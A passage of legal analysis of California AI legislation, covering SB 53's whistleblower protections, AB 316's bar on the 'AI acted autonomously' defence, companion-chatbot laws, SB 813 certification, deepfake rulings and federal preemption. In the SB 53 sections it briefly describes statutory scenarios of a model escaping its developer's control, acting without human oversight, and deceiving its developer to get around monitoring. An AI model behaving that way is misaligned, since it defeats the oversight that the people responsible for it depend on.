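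The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be foreseeable, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
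- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not fit the second category, even if it would cause enormous damage. The single-incident rule also excludes some large harms. If a model endangered hundreds of people through many separate events, an employee might have no protected way to report the combined risk unless it also involved a violation of law.

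An employee can report a qualifying danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports.

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors protected | Generally no | Yes, if they worked on hazardous capabilities | Generally no |
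| Danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; covered employees only |
| Where to report such a danger outside the company | No protected route | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required | Required for large developers |

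Large developers must let covered employees report these dangers anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell senior officers and directors about reports and responses every quarter. But anonymity may not last. If only twenty people can use the channel and three of them know about a particular test, managers can probably work out who wrote the report, and the law does not explicitly stop them from trying.

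The channel is also easier to qualify for than the protection against retaliation. An employee needs only good faith to use it, but can sue under section 1107.1 only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. An honest employee who badly misread a test result could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and fired them.

SB 53 gives workers who qualify the same favourable burden of proof as existing law. If the engineer shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and, if she wins, to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the $10,000 state penalty for retaliation is trivial for a large developer. The engineer's own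 lawsuit is a stronger deterrent because lost pay and legal fees could cost the company far more.

### The September 2025 changes

The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protection. This made SB 53 consistent with section 1102.5, as business groups wanted, since they objected to rewriting whistleblower law "for just one industry". But AI companies often hire outsiders for safety tests, including red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). People hired to look for dangerous behaviour may therefore have no protection if they report it. SB 1047 had protected contractors, but only those who worked on hazardous capabilities. SB 53 could have done the same without extending employment law to every supplier.

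The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups still argued that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and more flexibility in the 15-day reporting deadline because a company may still be investigating. These objections are reasonable when a company files a form late, but weaker when it conceals a serious incident, since $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large. Reserving a high maximum for deliberate or dangerous violations would have addressed the complaint about paperwork.

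Wiener also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model now counts only if it results in death, injury or property loss, and loss of control only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An employee who learns of a near miss therefore often cannot accuse the company of failing to report an incident, and has to rely on the narrower protection for catastrophic risks.

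Both sides complained that this protection was vague. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed an earlier version because it left too much to the "subjective interpretation" of whistleblowers and regulators. The Institute for Law & AI worried that the uncertainty would discourage employees from speaking up, because nobody can say with confidence whether an untested danger would kill 49 people or 51. An employee who misjudges the law has more to lose than the company, because they may lose their job and have no legal claim, while the company has to spend time answering a mistaken report. The reasonable cause standard gives employees some room for error, but how much will depend on the courts.

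### Enforcement since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Workers can call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff pass reports to the appropriate agency. If a company has broken the law, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. But the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a grave danger and the company has broken no law. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour either.

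Staffing may limit enforcement too. The state Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year after the first year under the version of the bill that would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The final law gave that work to the Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly Appropriations Committee then described the department's costs as unknown but potentially significant, depending largely on whether the Attorney General brings cases. The committee expected the cost to start in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if the department hired staff for those cases.

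SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised, combined data on whistleblower reports every year, beginning in 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The data should provide the first official measure of how often workers use the law, but it will not show whether a particular warning was right or what the company did about it.

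## Private lawsuits, barred defences and the limits set by federal law

SB 53 protects some workers who report a dangerous AI model, but it does not compensate members of the public whom the model later injures. They have to sue, usually under the negligence rule in section 1714(a) of the Civil Code. SB 1047 relied on the Attorney General to enforce it and did not change that rule. Since 2025, the Assembly Judiciary Committee has also reviewed bills that change private lawsuits, the broadest of which is AB 316.

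### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025). The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. Its definition of AI covers almost any system that infers from its input what output to produce, so the rule applies to a shop with a customer-service chatbot as well as to a frontier developer.

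The committee was concerned about causation. A careless defendant can escape liability if an independent event breaks the link between the carelessness and the injury, and a company might argue that its AI system's decision was such an event. Shiran Zohar, who wrote the committee analysis reprinted in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), knew of no American case in which a defendant had made this argument, and of only one elsewhere.

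That case began in 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline required customers to request the discount before flying, and it refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

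Suppose that a Californian passenger lost $600 in the same way and sued for negligence. AB 316 would stop the airline from arguing that the chatbot had acted on its own. The airline could still try to show that:

- it took reasonable care, because it had tested the chatbot on refund questions and corrected the errors it found;
- the false answer caused no loss, because the passenger would have bought the same ticket anyway to reach the funeral;
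- it could not have foreseen the answer, because the passenger had deliberately tricked the chatbot into giving it;
- the passenger was partly to blame for ignoring a link to the correct policy.

If a jury accepted the last argument and assigned a quarter of the fault to the passenger, the award would fall to $450. Air Canada lost when it made a similar argument about a link, but AB 316 does not prevent a defendant from raising it.

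The enacted law is narrower than the one Zohar described to the committee. Zohar expected companies to argue that an AI system had "acted unforeseeably" and wrote that the bill sought to rule out that argument. Amendments in September 2025 expressly preserved evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the danger, but not that its model made an independent decision. Much of the evidence for those two arguments will be the same, so judges will have to decide which one a defendant is making.

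Zohar also made a mistake about shared fault. In the analysis's main example, a software company skips safety tests, and a self-driving car that uses its software hits a pedestrian. Zohar wrote that any fault by the car manufacturer would reduce what the pedestrian recovered. In California this is true of compensation for pain and suffering, but each careless defendant is liable for all of the medical bills and lost wages. If the bills and lost wages came to $400,000, pain and suffering came to $600,000, and the software company bore 60 per cent of the fault, the pedestrian could collect $760,000 from it, rather than the $600,000 implied by Zohar's description.

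### The objections and the votes

TechNet, a network of technology executives, told the committee that AB 316 risked creating strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it was not careless. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) responded that the bill did not alter the basis for liability. This is correct, since a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or whatever else the claim requires. The Privacy Committee's staff also thought the autonomy defence was unlikely to succeed even without the bill, which suggests that AB 316 changes little in ordinary cases. It could matter more when nobody can trace an AI system's action to a human design choice.

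Chamber of Progress complained that the bill barred some defence arguments before the state had settled when plaintiffs could sue. It predicted a flood of claims against companies at every level of the industry. The bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to wait for the courts. The institute pointed out that it had taken 25 years to establish that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop.

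TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a more precise objection. They accepted the bill's aim but feared that a judge might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even if it was relevant to causation or another party's fault. The September amendments largely dealt with this concern.

The Judiciary Committee passed AB 316 12–0 on 25 March 2025, and the Assembly passed it 70–1 in May, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Tina McKinnor cast the only vote against it. Nobody opposed it on the Senate floor or in the final Assembly vote, and Newsom signed it on 13 October.

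### A right to sue over companion chatbots

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, created a new legal claim against the operators of companion chatbots, whereas AB 316 affects claims that people can already bring. Companion chatbots are AI systems that can act as a user's friend or romantic partner. Newsom signed the bill on the same day as AB 316. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to tell users they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

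A person injured by a violation can seek a court order, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum helps because emotional harm is hard to measure in dollars, but its value depends on how courts count violations. If a child talked to a chatbot for twelve hours without a reminder, the operator might have committed one violation or four.

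That October, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they were not foreseeably capable of specified harmful behaviour. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that Newsom thought this might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational AI and that he promised to build on SB 243 in 2026. His objection had some merit, because a developer can reduce the chance that a chatbot will say something harmful but can rarely show that it is incapable of doing so.

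The result was SB 1119, which Padilla wrote with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. It replaced the ban with duties such as risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits. Under the version described in the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffered actual harm could sue for actual and punitive damages. Unlike SB 243, this version set no minimum award, so a family whose child suffered modest harm might recover more under the older law. They could still use that law because the bill's remedies added to existing ones.

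The committee passed SB 1119 in June 2026, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists Kalra, the committee's chair, as a coauthor.

### Automated decisions and public enforcement

Bauer-Kahan's bills on automated decision systems, which help make decisions such as who gets a job, a flat or a loan, moved away from private lawsuits. AB 331, in 2023, would have let people sue if a discriminatory system harmed them. Its 2024 successor, AB 2930, dropped that right and left enforcement to public authorities. Late amendments limited AB 2930 to employment, but Bauer-Kahan still withdrew it at the end of the session.

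Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which covered a wide range of decisions and again left enforcement to public bodies, including the Attorney General. It would have given people the right to know about an automated decision, correct the information behind it and appeal. The Assembly passed the bill 50–16 and the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 11–2, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). Bauer-Kahan then postponed it to 2026. LAist reported that she wanted more time to talk to Newsom and more than 70 opponents.

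Amendments in August 2026 narrowed the bill substantially, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from OCBC, a business group in Orange County. Even after the delay, the Senate had not passed the bill when the Legislature finished voting on 31 August.

Giving up private lawsuits did not win over the bills' opponents, because the duties themselves were costly. A company would have had to assess its systems and answer appeals whether or not anyone could sue. The concession also weakened the bills for the people they were meant to help. A rejected job applicant could still have brought a claim under existing discrimination law, but would have depended on a government lawyer to enforce the new duties.

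### SB 813 and the safe harbor for certified developers

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered companies protection from lawsuits. The Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too quickly for an ordinary government agency to regulate. They said independent experts could update safety standards faster, and protection from lawsuits would give companies a reason to meet them. They also argued that developers would know in advance what the law required, instead of learning it from a jury in a negligence case after an injury.

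The staff analysis in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gave the hypothetical example of a taxi company that noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway, and one killed a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the developer or the taxi company for negligence. Certifiers would have competed for customers, which could have tempted them to lower their standards. They would also have audited their own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

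The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already tell a jury it had followed a certifier's good standards, and that poor standards should not defeat a victim's claim. This is a convincing objection to full immunity, but it does not give developers the certainty that supporters wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed the bill, partly because its standards were vague and the certifiers might exclude industry's views.

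In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence to the contrary. But plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to produce evidence of carelessness, so the presumption would have given developers very little extra protection.

McNerney later removed it altogether. The law Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for choosing and regulating independent verification organisations by 2028. Companies can choose whether to use these organisations. A good assessment may still help a developer show that it was careful, but does not block a lawsuit.

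### Other AI liability bills

The table covers the other main bills. AB 1064 and SB 1119 appear again for comparison.

| Bill | Subject | Who may sue, and for what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (2025) | Children's chatbots | Attorney General for a civil penalty; harmed children or their parents for damages | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| SB 7 (2025) | Automated decisions at work | Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors for a civil penalty | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
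| AB 412 (2025) | Copyrighted material in AI training | Copyright owners for damages | Passed the Assembly; the Senate held it over in July 2025 |
| AB 621 (2025) | Sexual deepfakes | Victims for damages; public prosecutors for civil penalties | Newsom signed it in October 2025 |
| SB 947 (2026) | Automated discipline and dismissal | Public authorities only | Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 |
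| SB 1119 (2026) | Children's chatbots | Public prosecutors for civil penalties; harmed children or their parents for damages | Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 |

SB 947 was McNerney's second attempt at the subject of SB 7, which Newsom had objected to because it required notices even for harmless tools. The new law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the system was the main basis for the decision, a person must review and corroborate that decision, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026).

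SB 1119 was the only bill covered in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) that created a private right of action. The law firm found that the others relied on state agencies, the Attorney General or both for enforcement. Another 2026 law, SB 690, abolished a private right to sue over some forms of electronic tracking.

### Deepfake laws, free speech and Section 230

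A federal court can block a law even after its bill has passed every committee, as California's laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) show. In 2019 the state passed two such laws, both by Assemblymember Marc Berman. AB 602 let people sue over sexual deepfakes made without their consent. AB 730 let candidates sue over deceptive deepfakes distributed within 60 days of an election with actual malice, which means knowing that the material was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. AB 730 exempted satire and parody.

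AB 621 later strengthened the law on sexual deepfakes. It raised the maximum statutory damages for malicious conduct from $150,000 to $250,000 and extended liability to businesses that knowingly help deepfake pornography sites operate.

Two laws expanded the election rules in 2024. AB 2839 extended the period to 120 days before an election, covered election officials and voting equipment as well as candidates, and let many more people sue. It also required parody to carry a label. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove some election deepfakes and label others.

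Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In October 2024 John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839. The First Amendment allows a state to restrict political speech because of its content only if the restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that deepfakes could threaten elections but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He reasoned that the state could have relied more on counter-speech and that the required label would have filled Kohls's entire screen. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025.

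Mendez also ruled against AB 2655 that month, but for a different reason. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posted. AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers by making them responsible for their users' deepfakes. Because Section 230 was enough to decide the case, Mendez did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

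These rulings do not apply straightforwardly to chatbots. Section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's content, but a chatbot's answer comes from the operator's own system. The First Amendment question is harder, because people have a right to receive information as well as to speak. Zohar noted in the AB 316 analysis that companies in AI cases had been raising both defences instead of blaming the AI. AB 316 leaves both available.

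One case concerned a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that product liability law did not apply because the chatbot was a service. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The ruling helps plaintiffs under SB 243 and SB 1119, but it does not bind California courts.

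The committee's staff raised the same risk when they reviewed SB 1119, warning that courts had blocked or delayed some of California's earlier online child-safety laws, beginning with the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. In September 2026, Newsom signed a bill that repealed that Act and replaced it with a stricter one. SB 1119 has a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part. Its rules on what a chatbot may say to a child seem more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than its audits or parental controls.

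### Federal preemption

Congress could also displace California's AI laws directly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. It exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so a negligence claim under section 1714(a) would probably have survived, but rules written only for AI, such as those in SB 243, could have become unenforceable. Senators tried tying the moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it.

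In an executive order that December, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Trump also told his advisers not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, which could spare much of SB 243 and SB 1119.

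Congress had not passed a general preemption law by the time Newsom finished signing the 2026 bills. WilmerHale reported that AI executives met Trump in Washington that week and endorsed a federal approach based on industry self-regulation. If Congress does act, the effect on private lawsuits will depend heavily on the statute's wording. A statute that displaced only AI-specific state rules would remove AB 316's ban on the autonomy defence but leave the underlying negligence claim. One that also barred tort claims over AI could leave an injured person with no claim under state law.
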